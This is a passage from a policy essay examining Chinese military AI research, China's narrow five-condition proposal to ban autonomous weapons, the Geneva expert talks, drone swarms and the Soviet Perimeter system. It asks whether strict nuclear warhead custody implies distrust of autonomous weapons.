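Students and researchers at the Rocket Force's engineering university have published many papers on recognising objects in satellite images. Some deal with hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light and can help show what a surface is made of. Others try to make a program trained on one set of images work on another. Several Chinese companies have launched satellites with AI chips, which process images on board and could shorten the time between seeing a target and attacking it.

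Kania thought the Rocket Force might already be making limited use of AI to analyse satellite data, but she has much stronger evidence of research than of use. A method for classifying satellite images can also be used in farming or map-making, and a university paper does not prove that any missile unit has the software.

Other researchers were working on target recognition for the missiles themselves. Some used images from synthetic aperture radar, which are made from radar echoes and can be taken at night and through cloud. A missile with this technology compares its sensor data with examples of the target and steers towards the best match. Kania expected autonomous control to improve China's cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, some of which may be able to carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

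The speed of hypersonic weapons gives their designers a practical reason to automate them. These weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and cover 100 kilometres in little more than a minute. A person would have hardly any time to examine an image and correct the weapon's course.

This kind of guidance can leave the choice of target to people. If a commander orders a strike on one particular air defence radar, the missile only has to find it. If he instead orders a strike on any warship in an area and the missile finds three, its software chooses which ship to attack. Kania describes many of the technical advances as incremental improvements in guidance and precision, and does not establish which Chinese missiles, if any, choose between targets in this way.

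### Advice for commanders

The CMC's Joint Staff Department has called for AI, big data and cloud computing to support decisions in the joint operations command system. Some Chinese defence academics expect war to become so fast that commanders will have to rely on AI. Military writers describe a possible three-stage shift in which people first approve each action, then only supervise machines they can stop, and finally leave the machines to fight on their own.

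These were predictions about warfare in general, not plans for nuclear weapons, and not all senior officers wanted to remove people. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the CMC's science and technology commission, expected the highest form of intelligence to be a "human-machine hybrid".

Kania knew of no nuclear units connected to the "integrated command platform" that links the Rocket Force with the other services. If the military installed an AI tool on that platform to plan air strikes, the tool would therefore not automatically reach a nuclear brigade. But she thought the conventional and nuclear forces' communications and intelligence systems depended on one another to some extent, so a fault in one might still affect the other.

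Kania's most specific example of decision support comes from press reports she considered credible. The navy was planning to update the computers on its nuclear submarines with an AI system that would reduce the commanding officer's workload and mental burden. Chinese researchers had already worked extensively on identifying underwater sounds, which could help a captain decide whether a faint noise came from an enemy submarine or a fishing boat.

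The reports do not establish that the system was meant for China's missile submarines, since some of its attack submarines are also nuclear-powered. Even on a missile submarine, help with identifying sounds would affect how the captain avoided detection, not the launching of missiles. The reports also described a plan announced before 2019, which is weak evidence of what any submarine carries in 2026.

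AI can also play through simulated wars. The Chinese military has not fought a major war since 1979, and the simulations produce data that it cannot get from experience. But a program trained this way learns the simulation designers' assumptions about how an enemy behaves. If the designers misjudge how the United States would react to a nuclear alert, the program will repeat their mistake, and its output will still look precise.

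### Communications and Chinese warnings about error

New communications technology could help China's leaders reach their forces without giving machines any part in launch decisions. China has built a network between Beijing and Shanghai for quantum key distribution, which shares encryption keys using particles of light. Eavesdropping disturbs the particles, so users can detect it. Kania found signs that the military had begun to use quantum communications, but thought outsiders could hardly verify any use of them for nuclear forces.

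Quantum communication protects a message from interception but does not keep a damaged link working, so American experts doubted its value for nuclear command. Chinese scientists acknowledged that quantum communication with submarines was at an early stage and faced major obstacles. Cloud computing would let headquarters combine data from many units, but an attacker who broke into the shared system could compromise all of them at once.

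Chinese specialists admit that some of the technology is immature. In the writings Kania examined, they voiced fewer worries about software misjudging an attack, and most of the warnings about AI error in her survey are her own. American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue have warned about AI interfering with nuclear command networks.

A China Daily commentary on the Chinese government's 2021 paper on military AI called for international standards to prevent AI from becoming "a decision-maker for weapons use". China Daily is a state newspaper that writes largely for foreigners, so the commentary indicates what Beijing wants other countries to do. Technical papers better show what worries the people building the systems, and those in Kania's survey are mostly about making the software work.

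### The 2018 proposal to ban autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Not all of them use AI. Governments discuss them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

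On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation in Geneva said for the first time that it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. That week, campaigners welcomed China to a list of 26 countries calling for a ban (Human Rights Watch, 2018). The American think tank CNAS reported in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that the delegation stressed its ban was "limited to use only". Countries could still have developed, built and stored the weapons. China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first also restricts only their use, and it has not stopped China from enlarging its arsenal.

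A few days earlier China had issued a position paper describing the weapons it meant. Lawfare, which carried the same article as CNAS, quotes its definition. It has five conditions:

- **Lethality.** The weapon carries enough explosive, or has some other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy.** No human intervenes in or controls the task at any point from beginning to end.
- **Impossibility of termination.** Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
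- **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the scenario or the target.
- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses the same conditions to divide autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable". It suggests a legal ban on weapons that have all five characteristics. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous if they are always under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the laws of war. The paper would let countries choose their own measures for regulating these weapons.

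### A drone with an off switch

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. In a hypothetical case, an operator sends one over a battlefield with instructions to destroy armoured vehicles. The drone finds five, picks one and attacks without anyone's approval. The operator can make it break off at any time during the flight by pressing a button.

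This drone chose its own target, but it falls outside China's proposed ban. People can stop it with a button, so it does not meet the third condition, and that alone exempts it. It also does not meet the fourth, because it attacks only armoured vehicles, or the fifth, if its software does not learn in flight.

The button may be of very little use in practice. Suppose one operator supervises 40 drones, and all of them find targets within the same minute. He has a second and a half for each. In that time he would have to notice on a small screen that one of the vehicles was an ambulance, perhaps with no reason to suspect a mistake. If the enemy jams the radio link, the button stops working, but the drone can keep operating.

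China proposed rules for two categories of weapons, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", but some weapons fit neither. A drone that has lost its radio link is no longer "acceptable", because nobody can suspend it, but it is not "unacceptable" either, because it is not indiscriminate and does not learn. The weapons left out include the drones that armies might most want when jamming is heavy.

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that requiring all five conditions at once draws "a remarkably narrow line". That requirement leaves room for many of the autonomous weapons China is developing. He also thinks it becomes harder to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing when a machine made much of the choice and a person was only loosely involved.

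The fourth condition narrows the ban further. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so using a weapon that kills indiscriminately would be illegal even without a new treaty. Few militaries would want a weapon they could not stop and that might attack their own troops.

China's case for a narrow ban has some merit. It argued that autonomy in one part of an attack does not necessarily cause indiscriminate harm, and that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself is far less dangerous to civilians than an autonomous drone hunting people in a city. China also asked negotiators to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. But a broader ban could explicitly exempt the ship's gun, while China's proposal to ban only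 weapons that meet five conditions at once would also exempt the drone if it had an off switch.

### From Beijing's conditions to the Geneva talks

China has continued to call for restraint without committing to negotiate soon. In December 2021 it opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported. In October 2025 it told the United Nations that countries should show restraint in developing AI weapons. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), China would support a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", but countries should first agree on how to define the weapons and which of them to regulate.

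About a week later, China abstained when 156 countries backed a resolution urging action on a binding treaty. The United States and Russia voted against it. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, supported further expert talks and a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs". It did not mention the five conditions, but Mako writes that they remained unchanged in China's contributions to the expert talks through 2025.

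The experts in Geneva have since moved towards a broader description. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record, delegates discuss a draft covering systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the group finished that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its intended purpose. He added that a weapon falls outside the description if its operators choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, but not if they choose only a type of target.

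The loitering munition would count as an autonomous weapon under this description, even with an off switch, because it can attack without its operator, who specified only a type of target. It would therefore fall under the rules, but that alone would not make it illegal, because the experts plan to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others.

Like China, the United States asked the group for a narrower definition that included lethality. France opposed this because the laws of war do not define lethality. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so China did not block it. Governments now have an agreed working description, which removes part of Beijing's stated reason for waiting, even if the description does not bind them in a later treaty.

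On 21 November, two days after Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, a conference of the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Campaigners blamed the United States and Russia for weakening the outcome, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Beijing can easily support a treaty in principle while other countries resist it more openly. China's position will become clearer if the talks turn to banning something it wants to build.

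### Drone swarms

On the day in 2018 that China called for a ban in Geneva, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Drones in a swarm share information and coordinate with one another, so one operator can direct many of them. The air force also wanted the contest to explore new ideas for "intelligent-swarm combat", according to CNAS.

The contest did not contradict the proposal, because Beijing wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons. Drones in a contest need not carry explosives, and China's conditions would in any case permit a swarm that an operator can recall.

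A drone swarm can make several kinds of decision without a person. The drones have to avoid collisions, keep formation and replace any drone that drops out by themselves, because people could not manage this for dozens of aircraft at once. They can also divide a search area among themselves. A military could leave the choice of targets to an operator and automate everything else. The phrase "fully autonomous" suggests that the air force was interested in automating that choice too, but it might describe only how the drones fly.

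The contest is firm evidence that the air force wanted the technology in 2018, but not that China has since deployed a swarm or that any deployed swarm attacks without approval. Outsiders would struggle to establish whether a swarm had acted without approval even after an attack because, as Anews points out, public information often does not reveal how far a person was involved. For example, a video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether the operator or the drone chose the target.

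### From warning to execution

In its 2022 paper, China divided an attack with conventional weapons into observation, orientation, decision and action. Observation and orientation correspond roughly to the warning step of a nuclear launch, and action to its execution. China's list has no separate step for transmitting an order, and a weapon that chooses its own target does not need to receive one.

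| Example | Step | What the machine does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining radar and satellite data | Warning | Judges whether signals look like an attack | Company claims from 2018 and expert proposals |
| Analysing satellite images | Warning and choice of targets | Finds and identifies objects | Many research papers; Kania thought limited use possible |
| Submarine decision support | Advice before a decision | Reduces the captain's workload | Press reports of a planned upgrade |
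| The missile force's automated command system | Transmission | Carries orders and lets headquarters watch launch preparations | In use since about 1998 |
| Quantum communications | Transmission | Protects messages from interception | Signs of military use; nuclear use unverified |
| Target recognition in missiles | Execution | Steers towards a target, and might choose between several | Research papers; use on particular missiles unclear |
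| Drone swarms | Execution, possibly decision | Coordinates the drones, and might choose what to attack | A contest announced in 2018 |

The command system is the only one of these that the nuclear missile force is known to use, and it carries out steps that people set in advance. The research on warning bears most directly on the decision to use nuclear weapons, because a software error in interpreting a signal could lead leaders to launch.

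Of the conventional examples, a drone swarm could most easily end up selecting targets without human approval. An air force that wanted a person to approve every target would need a radio link that survived jamming and enough operators to keep up with the drones. Both become harder to provide as the swarm grows, so commanders may be tempted to let the drones select targets on their own, even if nobody planned this when the project began.

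## Does strict nuclear control show distrust of autonomous weapons?

China's leaders withhold nuclear warheads from the crews that would fire them, while their armed forces work on drones and missiles that could choose their own targets. Someone who knew only about the warheads might expect the leaders to hold the drones back too. The reasoning would run in three steps:

1. Leaders who refuse to leave warheads with their officers, even though this slows retaliation, value control above speed.
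2. A machine that decides for itself also escapes their control.
3. They will therefore resist letting machines decide, in conventional war as well as nuclear war.

Cunningham describes a leadership that habitually keeps strict control over its strategic weapons, which supports the claim about control and speed. Applying that claim to machines goes beyond her argument.

### Where the reasoning is weak

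If China's leaders expect weeks of rising tension before any nuclear attack, they lose little by keeping warheads in a tunnel, so the practice doesn't show that they prefer control to speed. It would be stronger evidence of that preference if they believed an attack could come within the hour. The same leaders can assign conventional missile brigades to regional headquarters, whose officers then have complete, usable weapons, so their caution depends on the weapon.

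The claim that machines escape human control when they make decisions confuses disobedience with error. An officer can refuse an order, act without one, or misjudge a situation in good faith. A machine cannot be disloyal, but it can misjudge, and its owners may not find out why. Podvig (2023) argues in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that when an AI system assesses whether an attack is under way, people cannot be sure it is correct, because they do not normally know how it reaches its conclusions.

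Complicated command systems were hard to understand even before AI. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific* (Hayes, 2021) quotes a senior American commander who said in 2019 that he was confident the US nuclear command system would work, and added, "I just don't know how and why it works".

Autonomous weapons might appeal to leaders who mainly fear disloyalty, but would not appeal to those who mainly fear mistakes. Storing warheads separately from missiles guards against both, so it does not show which fear is stronger.

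Strict nuclear control also does not show distrust of machines that only carry out fixed steps, such as the automated command network that strengthened the leaders' control over the missile force.

Even leaders who dislike autonomous weapons may never face a single decision about them. A drone swarm can gradually become more autonomous without anyone planning it, and stopping this would require a deliberate order and a way to check that units obeyed. Xi has instead urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Strict nuclear control has not prevented research on autonomous weapons, though it might still affect what leaders allow units to use.

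### A machine may obey better than an officer

If distrust of officers explains why China keeps its warheads in central custody, the same distrust could lead Beijing to replace officers wherever a machine can do their work. A missile that fires on a signal from the capital does not depend on officers who might join a faction, take a bribe or lose their nerve. This is the most damaging objection to the inference that strict nuclear control shows distrust of autonomous weapons, because it starts from the same premise that the leaders want control above all and leads to the opposite conclusion about machines.

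North Korea seems to combine strict custody with automation. Hayes writes that in 2014 it reorganised its missile command to connect Kim Jong Un directly to the nuclear forces through automated launch systems, "to ensure that his orders are followed". He also thinks that North Korea probably keeps its warheads off its missiles most of the time, under the control of a Party body, and that political commissars watch over their transfer to the missile units. If he is right, North Korea uses both for the same purpose. However, outsiders know even less about North Korea than about China, and Hayes describes automated systems that carry out Kim's decision but do not make it.

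*Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, names autocracies, democracies and the Islamic State as groups that might want such weapons. It warns that discussing only weapons from rich democracies could miss important trends. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that when any state replaces soldiers with autonomous weapons, it risks fewer of its people's lives by starting a war, which makes the war politically easier to start. An autocrat might also want these weapons because he would need fewer armed men who could turn on him, but that is speculation, and no published Chinese document cited so far gives it as a motive.

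A machine obeys whoever controls it, which weakens the objection. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, recounts that during the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters held the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, incommunicado. The Soviet defence minister was one of the plotters. Two years later, Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the Russian and American military establishments both held all the codes they needed to order a full nuclear attack, whatever the public believed about their presidents. If fewer people operated the force, someone who seized the codes would have fewer people to persuade.

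Chinese custody makes a plotter depend on several units that could refuse. Each step handed to a machine removes one chance for someone to refuse. Automation therefore helps a leader who worries about brigade commanders, but it could endanger one who worries about the generals closest to him. Xi's purges have reached both groups, but the men the Party accused of undermining his authority sat on the Central Military Commission (CMC). That gives him less reason to want a launch system that a handful of people could operate.

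### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union offers the best historical test, because a highly centralised state there gave machines part of the work of retaliating. In the 1970s its planners intended to absorb a nuclear attack and then strike back. This would fail if the attack killed the leaders or cut them off from the missiles. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was their answer. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs how it fitted into the command system:

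- **Permission.** In peacetime the system is physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the leaders suspect an attack, they send a preliminary command that makes it able to. The same command authorises at least one reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.
- **Checks.** The reserve post must confirm that nuclear weapons have exploded. It must also establish that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone.
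- **Transmission.** Command missiles carry the launch order over the country by radio, straight to individual silos and past every headquarters in between.

The Soviet military rehearsed the last stage on 13 November 1984. In Blair's account, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, the General Staff activated a radio station that sent a launch order to a communications rocket. The rocket relayed the order in flight to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo about 40 minutes after the rocket launched. American intelligence tracked both missiles and saw what looked like an ordinary test.

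People were clearly involved at the start. Podvig believes the preliminary command came from a conference call that included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Because it was not a launch order, they could have sent it fairly readily in a crisis. The dispute is over whether an officer at the reserve post still had to decide whether to fire once all its conditions were met, or whether the launch was automatic.

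Blair wrote that a small team had to be there for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. In a book passage quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, the journalist David Hoffman writes that the duty officers in the bunker could launch the command rockets, which leaves them a choice. A study from RAND, an American research organisation, describes an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from the national leadership. This could fit either account, since a duty officer in a bunker is not the national leadership.

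The best written evidence is a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Soviet Communist Party department that oversaw the defence industry. He complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would switch on in a crisis after notifying the enemy. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, concludes that the Soviet Union never built it and that Perimeter was only a means of communication. The dates support this conclusion, because Belyakov wrote after the 1984 exercise and so evidently did not regard the system tested in it as fully automatic.

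Former Soviet officials gave an American contractor conflicting accounts of whether the military had deployed an automatic trigger for nuclear retaliation. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya 2009) reports that Colonel General Danilevich said the military had considered a trigger with light, shock and radiation sensors, but found it "too dangerous and unreliable" and halted the work. Several others said that the military had deployed the trigger, for use only in crises. Some of them may have been thinking of a system that launches missiles from their silos automatically, without local crews. Podvig thinks that Blair confused this kind of launch with automatic retaliation.

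The surviving accounts also depend on one another. Podvig takes the conditions for the reserve post largely from a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer. According to Dill (2015), in *C3*, Blair owned the copy that researchers later put online. Hoffman wrote about Yarynich after his death. Historians can be confident that the command missiles existed and that the leaders had to enable the system in advance. An officer probably kept the final decision, but this is less certain. Podvig says that nobody knows how much freedom the crew of the reserve post had.

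Soviet leaders probably automated the transmission of the launch order and its execution in the silos, but not the decision to launch. They did not need to trust machines in general to do this. The same planners aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

The American answer to the same danger relied more on people. Blair notes that American commanders had authority to retaliate in much the same circumstances that would activate Perimeter, namely lost communications and nuclear explosions at home. Joe Cirincione, an American arms control expert, draws the same contrast in a Washington Times podcast (2024). Hayes describes the American command system as relatively flat and the Russian one as top-down. The comparison suggests that a government that refuses to delegate launch authority to generals may turn to automated systems sooner,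 though two countries are too few to establish a rule.

China could come under the same pressure, because a strike on Beijing could kill everyone entitled to order a launch. Its leaders can try to protect themselves and their communications, give some officers advance authority to launch, or build a system like the Soviet Perimeter. The more strictly they control officers, the more attractive such a system becomes. This is a prediction from the Soviet case, as there is no public evidence that China has built one.

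In Lima in 2024, Xi publicly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so he could not announce a fully automatic launch system without contradicting himself. Belyakov wanted to notify the enemy because a secret automatic system cannot deter anyone. Xi could still comply with the Lima statement by building the kind of system the Soviets more likely had, in which leaders give permission beforehand and an officer makes the final judgement.

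An advantage of Perimeter was that leaders who believed retaliation would happen even if they died had less reason to fire on a doubtful alarm. Podvig describes the Soviet procedures as giving the leadership the option of waiting for proof of an attack. A partly automated retaliation system could thus give people more time to decide, while a fast warning system could leave them almost none, even if the launch itself is not automated.

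### Nuclear weapons may be a special case

American practice also weakens the inference that strict nuclear control shows distrust of autonomous weapons. The president alone has the authority to order the use of American nuclear weapons (Harvey 2019, *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*). According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, a senior defence official told The Washington Post in February 2026 that a human would remain in the loop on nuclear use and that the Pentagon was not considering any policy of handing that decision to AI.

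In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says that the United States and about 40 other militaries have nevertheless deployed autonomous conventional weapons since the early 1980s. Nobody in Washington seems to find this inconsistent with human control over nuclear use. Beijing's affirmation of the same principle therefore does not set it apart, and gives little indication of what it will allow its drones to do.

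The two kinds of weapon differ most in the consequences of a mistake. Suppose that an army sends out 1,000 drones and 2 percent of them attack the wrong target. The 20 mistaken strikes might kill many civilians, but the government would survive and its engineers could change the software. If a nuclear system had a 2 percent chance of launching by mistake in a crisis, that one launch could destroy the government and the country. Leaders might accept the risk with drones and refuse it with nuclear missiles without being inconsistent in their attitude to machines.

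Conventional defence can also require automation, because a ship's crew has only seconds to stop an incoming missile. China's nuclear plans traditionally did not require such a fast response.

China and the United States do differ on custody, though. American forces keep nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, and American commanders held advance authority to use them from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. If strictness about nuclear weapons carried over to conventional ones, China should be noticeably more reluctant than the United States to let drones choose their targets. I see no such reluctance in its diplomacy. China's proposed ban is narrow enough to permit many such weapons, and both governments wanted the Geneva experts to adopt a tighter definition. Diplomatic positions are only a rough guide to what armed forces do in the field, but they are the most comparable evidence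 available.

Nuclear weapons may not be the only special case, since Chinese leaders also keep strict control over other strategic weapons. They might insist on approving any strike that could widen a war, such as an attack on American bases with long-range conventional missiles, but let a drone over a battlefield choose which vehicles to attack. On this view, how strictly leaders control a weapon depends more on how far its use could escalate a war than on whether a person or a machine chooses the target.

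### A small force that could afford to wait

Strict custody may also have little to do with doubts about officers' loyalty. Hayes attributes China's command system to a policy of keeping a small force that could absorb a first strike and then retaliate. For the same reason, he writes, China long had only minimal early warning radar. A government that plans to wait and does not expect a surprise attack does not need warheads on its missiles in peacetime, and storing them is cheaper and safer.

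Soviet history supports this explanation. At first the Soviet defence industry stored nuclear weapons in parts, because they were so complex that only specialists could assemble them. It released them to the military only when necessary. A special directorate of the defence ministry took over in 1958. The early ballistic missiles stood on combat duty without their warheads, much as Chinese missiles have since.

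In the second half of the 1960s the Soviet Union introduced silo missiles that could stay ready for long periods. Podvig writes that the custodians began fitting the warheads once a missile was in its silo and then transferred custody of the armed weapon to the crew. He adds that Soviet weapons received blocking devices like the American coded locks only much later, so for some years the safeguards were probably mostly procedural. The Party changed the custody arrangements to suit missiles that were worth keeping ready, and nothing in Podvig's account suggests that it had come to trust its officers more.

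China has not followed the same path so far. It could have armed some of its older silo missiles or its solid-fuel missiles in peacetime and apparently did not. Its small force explains part of the difference, since even a very ready Chinese force could not have matched the Soviet or American one. The factional struggles over nuclear weapons that Stokes describes also give the Party a reason to be careful that Soviet leaders did not have. Both causes have probably played a part, and the Party gave up little by guarding against its own officers because it expected to have time to prepare.

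### What should happen as the arsenal grows

The explanations fit the old Chinese force about equally well, but they diverge as the arsenal grows and China prepares to launch more quickly. The table lists what to expect under each explanation. These expectations are deductions from the arguments above, and only the loosening of custody around silos also has a precedent, in the Soviet Union.

| If strict custody reflects | China will probably | Evidence against it would be |
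|---|---|---|
| Fear of officers | Keep warheads in storage, or arm missiles only with codes held in Beijing | Many armed missiles that crews could fire unaided |
| A small force with time to prepare | Arm silo missiles once its warning system works, whatever the state of the officer corps | Warheads still in storage years after the system is complete |
| Distrust of machines in grave decisions | Have officers judge satellite and radar warnings separately, and limit drones that choose targets | Software that merges the warnings before anyone sees them, or routine use of such drones |
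| A preference for machines over officers | Replace crews with remote launch and remote monitoring, and perhaps prepare automatic retaliation | Continued reliance on crews and messengers as automation becomes easier |

The silos are the closest thing to a current test. According to Pentagon and FAS figures, most of the missiles already in them have no warhead. Leaders who feared their officers would be expected to keep the missiles unarmed, particularly during a purge. But leaders who meant to arm the silos would also leave them this way while waiting for more satellites and warheads. This second explanation becomes less plausible with each year that China has a working warning system and keeps the warheads in storage.

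Coded locks could make the test unreliable. If Beijing put warheads on its silo missiles but kept the codes, it would loosen physical custody without giving the crews any power to launch. Satellite photographs would look the same as if the crews could launch on their own.

A larger arsenal may also make the leaders more willing to rely on machines, even if their views on control stay the same. They could manage 200 warheads with one trusted organisation and a few regional stores, but more than 1,000 would require many more custodians and crews. Leaders who already distrusted officers would then have more people they might have reason to fear.

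The location of the warheads is therefore good evidence of how Beijing manages its officers, but not of how it views machines. Better evidence would come from the warning system, where software could influence a nuclear decision, and from the orders given to drone units for when they lose contact with their operators. China does not publish the details of either, and commercial satellite images cannot show them.
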